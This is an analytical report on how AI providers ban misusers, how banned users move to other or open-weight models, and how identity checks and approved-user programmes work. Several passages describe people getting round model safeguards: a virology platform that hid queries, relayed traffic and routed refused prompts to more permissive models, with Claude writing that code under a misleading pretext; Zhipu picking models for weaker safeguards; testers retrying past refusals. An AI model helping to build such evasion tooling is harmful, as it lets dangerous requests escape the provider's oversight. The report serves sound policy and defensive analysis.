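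Account networks overlap enough across providers to make sharing information about them worthwhile. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one China-linked group using software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and suggests that providers look for signs of such pools in their network data. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Resellers spread their traffic across cloud companies as well as the developers' own services, so a developer working alone may see only part of a network.

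Neither company reports how many returning users these exchanges have caught. Sharing can spread mistakes. If five providers act automatically on one false flag, an innocent developer loses access to all of them and has to appeal to each one separately. A shared signal is therefore better used as a reason to investigate than as grounds for a ban. Sharing also doesn't stop a banned user from moving to a provider that doesn't take part.

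## Moving to another provider or to an open-weight model

A banned user who does not return to the provider may continue the misuse with another company's model or with an open-weight model that no company controls. The misuse then stops appearing in the provider's records, but the victims may notice no difference.

### The net effect of a ban

A ban's benefit depends on what the user does next:

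Net effect = *B* − *S* − *V*

*B* is the harm the user would have caused if the provider had left the account open and done nothing. *S* is the harm the user causes anyway with a substitute model. *V* is the harm the provider could have prevented by watching the open account and, for instance, warning victims.

In a hypothetical case, a hacking group would use the provider's model to break into 20 companies over 13 weeks. The provider could warn three of the companies in time by reading the group's traffic. The table compares a ban that leaves the group with a poor substitute for the model and a ban that leaves it with a good substitute.

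| | Much weaker substitute | Nearly equal substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins with the original model (*B*) | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate compared with the original | 25% | 90% |
| Break-ins with the substitute (*S*) | 5 | 18 |
| Break-ins that warnings would have prevented (*V*) | 3 | 3 |
| Net break-ins prevented | 12 | −1 |

If the group switches to the nearly equal substitute, the ban leads to one more break-in than watching and warning would have. The ban reduces harm only if the group keeps less than 85% (1 − *V*/*B*) of its success rate.

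A short delay in switching can change the result. If the group needs two of the 13 weeks to switch, it commits about 15 break-ins with the better substitute instead of 18, and the ban prevents about two. *V* is also easy to overestimate. A fast attack leaves little time for a warning, and a provider that watches without acting is knowingly helping the attack. If the group moves to another provider that monitors it just as closely, the ban sacrifices much less visibility.

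### A biology platform that routed around refusals

The chikungunya grant application described earlier led Anthropic to a platform used by virologists at civilian and military institutions. Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries, so the platform sent its traffic through American servers. It also used a zero-retention service to hide the scientists' questions. The developers built the platform with Claude's help, using resellers and accounts with fake identities.

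Claude's refusals frustrated the scientists. Before Anthropic banned anyone, the developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform. It worked with partners to take down the relay networks and notified governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists could still reach Claude through zero-retention partners.

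The developers then changed the software to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Before releasing this version, they tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

The ban seems to have delayed the operator by a few days. Claude's refusals had a larger effect because they kept the most worrying requests away from Claude, but those requests went to other models. Anthropic does not name the other models or say how much they helped, so outsiders cannot estimate *S*. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the written results, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

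Anthropic learned about the new routing only because the operator had come back to Claude for coding help. A ban that kept the operator out completely would have removed that source of information. But Anthropic had shared its findings with the other companies, which could look for the platform in their own traffic.

Safeguards can also push a user towards a weaker model from the same provider. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in an unsupported region spent several weeks planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis, study design and ideas. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but the outcome it describes is better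 than in the platform case, because the researcher got less help and Anthropic could still see the requests.

### Zhipu's search for weaker safeguards

Zhipu, a Chinese developer that uses the name Z.ai abroad, wanted to improve the hacking skills of its open-weight GLM models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers used public collections of software flaws to write capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a test system to retrieve hidden text. They planned to collect a leading American model's solutions and train on them.

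Zhipu first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up on it because its cybersecurity safeguards made the campaign work poorly. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The other company's model solved the challenges, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded the solutions.

The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu may have lost little because the replacement was a rival's best model. After the campaign, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which by October was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic does not show how much the copied solutions contributed to that result. If they helped, the campaign also gave a better substitute to everyone else who loses access to a closed model.

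Zhipu and the biology platform both moved work because of refusals, not bans. Their cases therefore show that determined users compare providers' safeguards, but not how many banned users move.

### How good the substitutes are

A user who moves between the leading closed models loses very little capability. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 169 on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's at 166. The main difference for a malicious user is how strictly each company enforces its rules.

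Open-weight models are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of four months for 2026.

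The lag has been longer for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, against 171 for the best closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the estimate in its title on that difference. Tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July, published as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had "broadly held".

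| Measurement | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the closed model's release to the publication of Kimi's weights |

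A lag in months does not translate directly into a success rate. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. For a criminal who needs the data at the end of the attack, stalling there may be as useless as failing at the first step. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so many real networks would be harder even for the better models.

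Open-weight models have also been weaker at long tasks outside hacking. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked models to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the hidden checks, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

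On the other hand, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its money. These findings are compatible, because a model can handle a lot of everyday work and still fail at the hardest jobs.

The substitutes also improve quickly. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government test of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2%. By December, its successor matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on AISI's three new simulations. The tests were different, so the results don't show how large the improvement was. But a user who would have had a poor substitute in July may have a good one now.

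Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The AISI result suggests that the model kept a lot of its hacking ability, perhaps because general programming skill is useful for hacking too.

### A weaker model that does not refuse

Capability tests can understate how well an open-weight model would replace a closed one for a criminal. CAISI measured the closed models' abilities with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. In a separate test with the safeguards on, CAISI gave models ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, and GLM-5.2 never refused to continue. It refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but users who have the weights can remove those refusals.

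AISI's testers also got past occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, by retrying a few times. An attacker may therefore get further with a weaker model that complies than with a stronger one that refuses the crucial step.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it lacks a skill that the attack requires.

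Most owners of the 832 banned cyber accounts described earlier had used Claude to develop malware. The best Claude model available to them when that sample ended in March 2026 was probably Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 has since matched it on AISI's short tasks at every level of difficulty, so many of those people could now get similar help from a model they can download. For a fixed task like this, a ban delays access until open-weight models are good enough, and defenders can use that time to fix their systems.

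### Misuse after the move

Evidence about criminals who use open-weight models is limited, partly because nobody monitors a model on a private server. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5-Coder model to generate commands to run on a victim's computer. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, so Hugging Face could still have blocked its requests.

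Other cases combine closed and local models. A China-based defence researcher used Claude to build software that ranks radars and missile sites for attack, with 12 targets in Taiwan as its default scenario. Anthropic found that the researcher had also connected the software to a model they ran on an internal network. Russian freelancers used Claude to write code for a drone swarm in which a small language model on board each drone would choose whether to attack, observe or return. A ban can interrupt the development of such systems, but it cannot disable the local models they use.

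Some criminals still prefer commercial models. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, actually relied on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. Open-weight models have improved since then, so the same sellers might choose differently today.

Users who move to an open-weight model may still be supervised. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few private users own. Most people who want a large open-weight model will rent such chips or pay a hosting company, which can close their accounts. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But users can choose among many hosts, and a host that closes an account can't remove the model from someone else's server.

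There is even less evidence about OpenClaw users. Neither Anthropic nor Google has published figures on how many changed models after the plan restrictions. There is partial evidence from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and then extended it. Anthropic found that Xiaomi had saved its users' sessions, many of them run through OpenClaw and a similar tool, and replayed them to Claude to produce training data. The replayed sessions date from March and April, when Anthropic was moving OpenClaw to metered billing.

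Some OpenClaw users were using Xiaomi's model at that time, but they may have chosen it because it was free, and some may never have had a Claude plan. Most of them were presumably harmless, and for those users the move mainly affected their costs and the privacy of their data, since the sessions contained customers' names, email addresses and company information.

### What happened after bans elsewhere

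Researchers have measured behaviour before and after social media bans and police action against online crime. These studies can show how many people follow a community or service when it moves. AI providers have not reported comparable figures.

In 2015, Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), by Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues, analysed more than 100 million posts and comments. The researchers compiled lists of hateful terms typical of the two forums and compared the forums' members with similar users elsewhere on the site. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the forums they moved to did not become significantly more hateful.

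That is strong evidence that the ban improved Reddit, but it does not cover what departing users wrote on other sites. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed the users of two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to the independent websites that replaced them. Both new sites had significantly fewer posts, active users and newcomers, but the posts from the Donald Trump supporters showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move. A smaller community can still do more harm if its remaining members become more extreme.

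Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied a panel of more than 500,000 American users. Misinformation declined both overall and among the banned accounts' followers. The attack and the end of Trump's presidency also changed what people posted that month, so the bans may not explain the whole decline. The study did not measure what the banned users did on other platforms.

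The harassment forum Kiwi Farms more closely resembles a determined operator. In late 2022, several technology companies withdrew services the site needed to stay online. *No Easy Way Out*, by Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson, found that some activity moved to Telegram and to the forum's spare web addresses, and that the main site was back after several weeks of interruptions. Posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed.

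In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier and colleagues studied booters, illegal services that knock a victim's website or internet connection offline for a fee. They compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action. When police closed one booter, attacks fell only briefly. After a coordinated FBI operation in December 2018 closed several booters and led to arrests, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

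### Losing an audience and losing a tool

A speaker banned from a social media site loses followers, and a rival site with the same features is worth much less if few of them come along. The operator of an agent needs only another model that works, and nobody else has to move. The reductions on Reddit and Kiwi Farms therefore probably overstate what a provider can expect from banning an operator.

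The booter study is a better match because the customers wanted a tool and could buy it elsewhere. But closing a booter cuts off all its customers at once, while banning an AI account cuts off only one, so closing a reseller network would be more similar. The study suggests that such action works for longer when it hits several sellers together, though attacks fell by only a third.

Researchers can also learn less about what users do after an AI ban than after a social media ban. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could read the posts on the replacement websites, but researchers cannot read the prompts that a banned user sends to a private server. They would have to look for changes in the harm itself, such as the number of break-ins, which would be hard to connect with particular bans.

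### Whether displacement makes bans futile

It is easy to argue that bans are futile against work that does not need the best model. The dating-app studio, for example, mostly needed small talk from Claude. If an open-weight model could keep victims talking almost as well at a fraction of the price, a ban might do the studio little harm and could even increase its profit. The same applies to writing common malware, and a framework already connected to a second model removes most of the delay in switching.

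But many malicious users work hard to get the best closed models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The biology platform's operator also returned under new identities, even though it already had a permissive substitute for the refused prompts. They probably wouldn't have bothered if a downloadable model had met all their needs.

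These examples have their own bias, because providers see the users who come back, and those users are the ones who most need the closed model. Anyone who found an open-weight model good enough would disappear from the provider's records. The cases show that some banned users value access to Claude, but we can't use them to estimate what share do.

Friction also deters some people more than others. At Kiwi Farms it drove away mostly casual users, and the same is likely with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a scam on impulse may give up after a ban, while a professional group will install another model the same day. Those who give up may hold many of the accounts but cause a much smaller share of the harm. Biology could be different, because switching to a weaker model would set back a novice who depends on its guidance more than an expert who uses it to save time.

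Bans therefore make the most sense when an attack is under way, or when the work needs abilities that open-weight models still lack. In other cases, blocking the harmful requests or limiting the user to a weaker model may do more, because the provider can still see what the user is trying to do. The provider also has to keep checking requests that look harmless, which on the biology platform included the code that sent the dangerous ones elsewhere.

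## Identity checks and approved-user programmes

A provider can limit a risky capability to customers who prove their identity. A security firm can then get help writing attack code for its own tests, while an anonymous account stays open but gets the ordinary model with its usual refusals. The provider also decides on access before any harm occurs, and can consider documents and references as well as traffic.

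### What happens in an identity check

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025 and offered those that complete them access to advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic now checks some users too. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, or during "routine platform integrity checks". Anthropic does not explain why it picks a particular account.

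The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic rejects scans, digital IDs on a phone and student cards. It may also ask for a live selfie, which makes a photo of somebody else's passport less useful. Anyone verifying a company must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

Persona, a verification company, collects and keeps the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them or train models on them. If the check fails, the user can retry several times and then ask for help through a form.

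A provider can ban a user even when their identity document is genuine. Anthropic's help page links to an appeal form for such cases. An apparent earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude* listed being under 18 and creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban.

OpenAI is stricter about documents, but the consequences of failing are usually milder. Under *API Organization Verification*, the ID must come from a supported country or territory, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Staff cannot override a result or give details about it, but a customer who fails keeps their existing access. OpenAI sometimes checks whether a person may use its services at all, and it allows no exceptions to that process, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

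Small mistakes in an identity check can be hard to correct. A forum user called ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical card, and OpenAI's system then blocked the organisation from trying again. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer blames a similar lock on submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account in English. The developer had a passport with a matching English name but could not submit it.

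### Approved users in cybersecurity

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax their safeguards for security professionals. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, and on OpenAI's description of its Daybreak programme.

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity or business check; for organisations, API keys replaced every seven days |
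| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Proof of expertise, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Review together with the US government, at most 25 users |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
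| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code, specialist cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Applicants for the higher levels must supply much more than a passport. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report or client reference from the past year. These are harder to fake than an identity card, but they keep out some skilled people, since a self-employed tester can't supply two certified staff. Such a tester could still qualify through a company that has recently been publicly credited with finding a flaw.

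Approved users still face some limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level. Anthropic (2026) told a member of the programme by email that it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the member's status.

Members also accept more monitoring. Anthropic normally requires them to allow data retention, and its staff review automated safety flags. Organisations with an exemption for its most capable models can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. OpenAI treats zero data retention as a separate decision. Its Codex app leaves the relaxed safeguards off by default, so members' everyday coding stays under the standard ones.

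Identity checks and user approval do not control what an agent does with its tools. A tester may have permission to attack one company's server, but her agent may attack a neighbouring one by mistake. OpenAI therefore advises approved customers to check each proposed action against the agreed scope before the agent carries it out, and to block actions when no review is available.

An approved login is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. In the ShinyHunters case, attackers used a stolen API key for about three weeks. If the key had expired after seven days, they would have lost access at least two weeks earlier, unless they could also steal its replacement. On 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access.

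### Contesting a refusal

Anthropic lets a rejected applicant reapply after seven days with better evidence. Members who think a safeguard has wrongly blocked their work can send the details through a separate form, and staff review the block. The company aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

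OpenAI's applicants have fewer options. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that Persona accepted his identity but OpenAI refused him. OpenAI's staff replied that the programme did not support retries or appeals. The researcher says that Anthropic had approved him instantly and that a colleague had passed OpenAI's process after several tries on different devices. If so, a software fault may have caused his refusal, but neither he nor the support staff could establish this. OpenAI now allows another attempt when its system offers one.

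OpenAI has also admitted a fault in its verification process and, while correcting it, removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. A user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) says he had held approved access for more than a month, lost it this way, and then failed the new check. OpenAI may have had a valid reason to refuse him when he reapplied, but it gave him no reason he could contest.

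### Approval for biology

OpenAI lets eligible researchers at approved organisations apply for trusted access in biology, according to its guidance on safety checks. The guidance describes this route in far less detail than OpenAI describes Daybreak. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on at every level of its cyber programme, so joining the programme doesn't loosen them for virologists.

An approved-user programme for biology would need to approve projects as well as people, because identity checks address only part of the risk. A university can confirm that a scientist works there and has a licensed laboratory, which helps to rule out an impostor. But the scientists in Anthropic's dual-use cases appear to have been genuine experts, and the uncertainty was about what their institutions would do with the results.

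### A weaker model instead of a ban

In early 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Affected users could get the stronger model back by verifying their identity.

This approach is much easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban. In the earlier hypothetical, where only 8% of flags were right, an immediate cutoff was worthwhile only if it prevented more than eleven times as much harm as it would do to an innocent customer. Suppose that moving the account to a weaker model prevents half as much harm as a cutoff but does a twentieth of the damage to an innocent customer. The move is then worthwhile if the harm a cutoff would prevent is at least about 1.2 times the damage a cutoff would do.

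But users need to know about the switch. An agent midway through a long job may start making errors that the stronger model would have avoided, and its operator may spend hours looking for the fault in her own code. At first, OpenAI showed a notice only in a test version of its command-line tool. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained of "false triggers" and quoted OpenAI's promise to add notices elsewhere.

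OpenAI changed how it handles suspicious requests for GPT-5.6. It now holds them for a further automated check, and the user can retry on a faster, weaker model. After many flags, OpenAI can temporarily check every request on the account, including ones unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI says a notice does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

OpenAI has not published an error rate for either system. It expected the GPT-5.3-Codex measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but they could do so and still disrupt most security workers. If security work made up 1% of traffic and all the rerouted requests came from it, rerouting 0.5% of traffic would disrupt half of that work.

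### Russian passports and the rule on location

In October 2026, several Claude users complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. Anthropic had charged one of them for his subscription two days earlier, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). He said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans. One published a notice that cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations and a staff review, but did not name the violation.

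Anthropic's published policy restricts use by location and has no rule on nationality. It lists the countries where people may use its products, which include New Zealand but not Russia, so a Russian citizen in Auckland may use Claude and a New Zealander in Moscow may not.

A passport proves citizenship but is weak evidence of where its holder lives. If an account connects through a VPN and its user has a Russian passport, a provider could reasonably look more closely and ask for a visa, a lease or a local bank statement. If it bans the account because of the passport alone, it is in practice applying a nationality rule. According to Meduza's summary of the online complaints, the bans also affected Russians who lived abroad without a residence permit. That would be consistent with a crude attempt to establish location from official documents, but it would still be unfair to someone with a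 valid visa.

The users may instead have been banned because they opened their accounts in Russia or shared servers with banned accounts. People whose Russian passports passed would have little reason to post about it, so the complaints cannot show how often such a check ends in a ban. Some users with Chinese passports passed the check, which counts against a ban on citizens of every unsupported country but not against one aimed at Russians. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints. It could settle the question by publishing how often accounts in supported countries are closed after a check, by passport nationality.

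OpenAI openly restricts verification by issuing country, accepting only documents from supported places. In *Organization Verification Policy*, forum users unsure whether a Russian ID would pass could only suggest trying it. OpenAI also accepts residence permits, which may help some foreigners. Those who fail the check keep the access they had.

### What customer checks did in banking

Banks have much longer experience with identity checks than AI providers, because rules against money laundering require them to know their customers. Some AI proposals borrow from those rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls for similar checks on buyers of large amounts of computing power.

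*Global Shell Games* (2014) reports a field experiment on how much such checks obstruct people who want to hide. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. These firms fall under the same international standards as banks. About 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach an average of about 8 firms in rich countries to get an offer of an untraceable company, and about 25 in tax havens, where firms followed the rules more closely.

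Stricter checking therefore roughly tripled the number of attempts needed. But each attempt was only an email, so even 25 would hardly stop a determined criminal. The experiment also measured how hard it is to form a company anonymously, and opening a false bank account may be harder or easier.

The second effect is de-risking, in which banks drop whole groups of customers. In a 2015 World Bank survey of firms that send migrants' money home, 28% of responding firms and 45% of their agents had lost access to banking services. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that an estimated 80% of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customer types that drew extra scrutiny under money-laundering rules. Some of those customers may have been too risky to serve, so the figures are an upper limit on the unfairness.

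A bank can close a whole group's accounts without any prejudice against the group. Suppose the group has 100 customers who each bring in $100 a year, and one of them will cost the bank a $15,000 fine. If the bank serves everyone unchecked, it loses an average of $50 per customer. A check thorough enough to find the guilty customer costs $120 per person, more than the $100 each brings in. The bank's cheapest choice is to close all 100 accounts, although 99 of the customers have done nothing wrong.

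When a $20 subscriber's identity documents need expert review, an AI provider has a financial reason to refuse the customer instead. Rejecting every passport from a country where it doesn't offer its service costs less than finding out which holders live elsewhere. Regulators or the provider itself can change this incentive by counting wrongful refusals as well as missed offenders.

### Borrowed identities

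Identity checks raise the price of a replacement account, which matters most to an operation that needs many. Under the earlier hypothetical limits, the dating-app network would have needed 1,389 accounts in two weeks. If each person could have only one account, it would need 1,389 people willing to show their faces. At $20 each, the accounts would cost about $27,800, or 1.2 cents per message, compared with 0.3 cents at $5 each.

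Live selfies do little to stop someone who has agreed to pass the check for others. Banks have the same problem with money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts. Europol announced in 2023 that one international operation had identified 10,759 money mules, most of whom had presumably passed their bank's identity check with their own documents. A reseller of model access can use such people too, and after one successful check it can pass on requests from customers the provider has never verified. Malware that steals a logged-in session avoids the check entirely.

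Identity checks work better against an individual who comes back under their own name. If OpenAI had held verified documents for both of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's accounts, it could probably have linked them. But it would have had to collect those documents before it knew which user was dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that about 800 million people used the company's systems. If a universal check wrongly failed one honest user in a thousand, about 800,000 people would lose access.

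### Privacy and people without papers

People who pass an identity check also lose some privacy. A dissident or an abuse victim may have good reasons not to link her legal name to her questions, and a provider's promise not to misuse the data does not protect her from a court order or theft. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said attackers had accessed a support contractor's system and might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

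Others cannot complete the check because they lack an accepted document. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to want an API account, but the rules also exclude people who have a temporary paper licence or have sent their passport away for renewal.

A provider can get much of the benefit of an identity check while learning less about the user. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes age checks in which another company, Yoti, examines the user, tells Anthropic only whether the person passed, and then deletes the images. A similar service could give each identity document a permanent code, so that the provider could recognise a banned user who returned with the same document without learning their name. The code would itself be sensitive, and it would miss someone who used a second passport or a borrowed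 one.

The case for full identity checks is strongest for tools in the higher cybersecurity tiers, because few people need these tools, the possible harm is large, and applicants can usually show a professional record. The case is much weaker for ordinary chat and coding, where checks would burden many harmless users and a malicious user could often switch to an open-weight model.

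## How often bans are wrong and whom they hit

The most useful public evidence on wrongful bans is Anthropic's half-yearly count of banned accounts, appeals, and appeals that reversed the ban (Anthropic, 2026). The series begins with the second half of 2024, which Anthropic (2025) covered in a report on platform security. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Overturns as a share of bans |
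|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the last period, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while the number of overturned bans rose 25-fold. If the overturn rate had stayed at 3.3%, Anthropic would have overturned about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000.

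Anthropic's report does not explain the increase. Its systems may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A single faulty detection rule could also have caused thousands of bans that staff then reversed together. A change in the grounds for bans is a less likely explanation, because the overturn rate barely moved when the stated grounds became broader between the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second (Anthropic, 2026).

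Delays could distort the rate too. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, the overturn rate among decided appeals was about 14%. Some of the 42,000 overturned bans may also date from 2025.

### Why the same figures fit very different error rates

The number of overturned bans alone can't establish how many bans were wrong. In early 2026, 0.37% of bans were overturned, but that is the share of wrongful bans only if every ban without a successful appeal was correct. Applying the 10.6% overturn rate among appealed bans to all 11.4 million bans gives about 1.2 million wrongful bans, but this estimate is right only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned.

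Bans that nobody appeals are probably justified more often than those that users appeal, because someone who runs a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban when a new account costs a few dollars. But many innocent people never appeal either. Some had used a free account twice and don't care, and others expect a form to achieve nothing. Users must also log in to the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form, which excludes anyone who has lost the password.

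Reviewers also make mistakes in both directions. They may reject an appeal from an honest security tester whose transcripts look alarming, and restore the account of a fraudster with a plausible story. Both hypothetical scenarios in the table produce exactly the totals that Anthropic published for early 2026.

| | Wronged users often appeal and usually win | Wronged users rarely appeal and often lose |
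|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 87,000 (0.8% of bans) | 1.79 million (15.7% of bans) |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 50% | 5% |
| Their appeals that succeed | 80% | 40% |
| Rightly banned users who appeal | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Their appeals that succeed | 2% | 2% |
| Total appeals | 398,000 | 398,000 |
| Total overturns | 42,000 | 42,000 |

The second scenario has twenty times as many wrongful bans. More detailed appeal statistics, such as separate figures for paying customers and new free accounts, would narrow the range a little, but no analysis of appeals can show how many innocent people did not appeal.

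### How to measure the error rate

A provider could measure it by drawing a random sample of bans and reviewing them again, whether or not anyone appealed. The number of accounts it needs is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the expected share of wrongful bans and *m* is the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level. If *p* is 10% and the provider wants to estimate it to within one percentage point, it needs a sample of 3,457 accounts. That is enough to tell the two scenarios apart easily.

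A simple random sample would still provide little information about ordinary customers. If 95% of the bans hit accounts created in bulk, the sample would include only about 173 other accounts, and the margin of error for that group would be about 4.5 points. The provider should draw a second sample of 3,457 from banned accounts that had paid or had been in use for more than a month. At half an hour per account, reviewing both samples would take two people about a year, which is a small expense for a company that bans millions of accounts.

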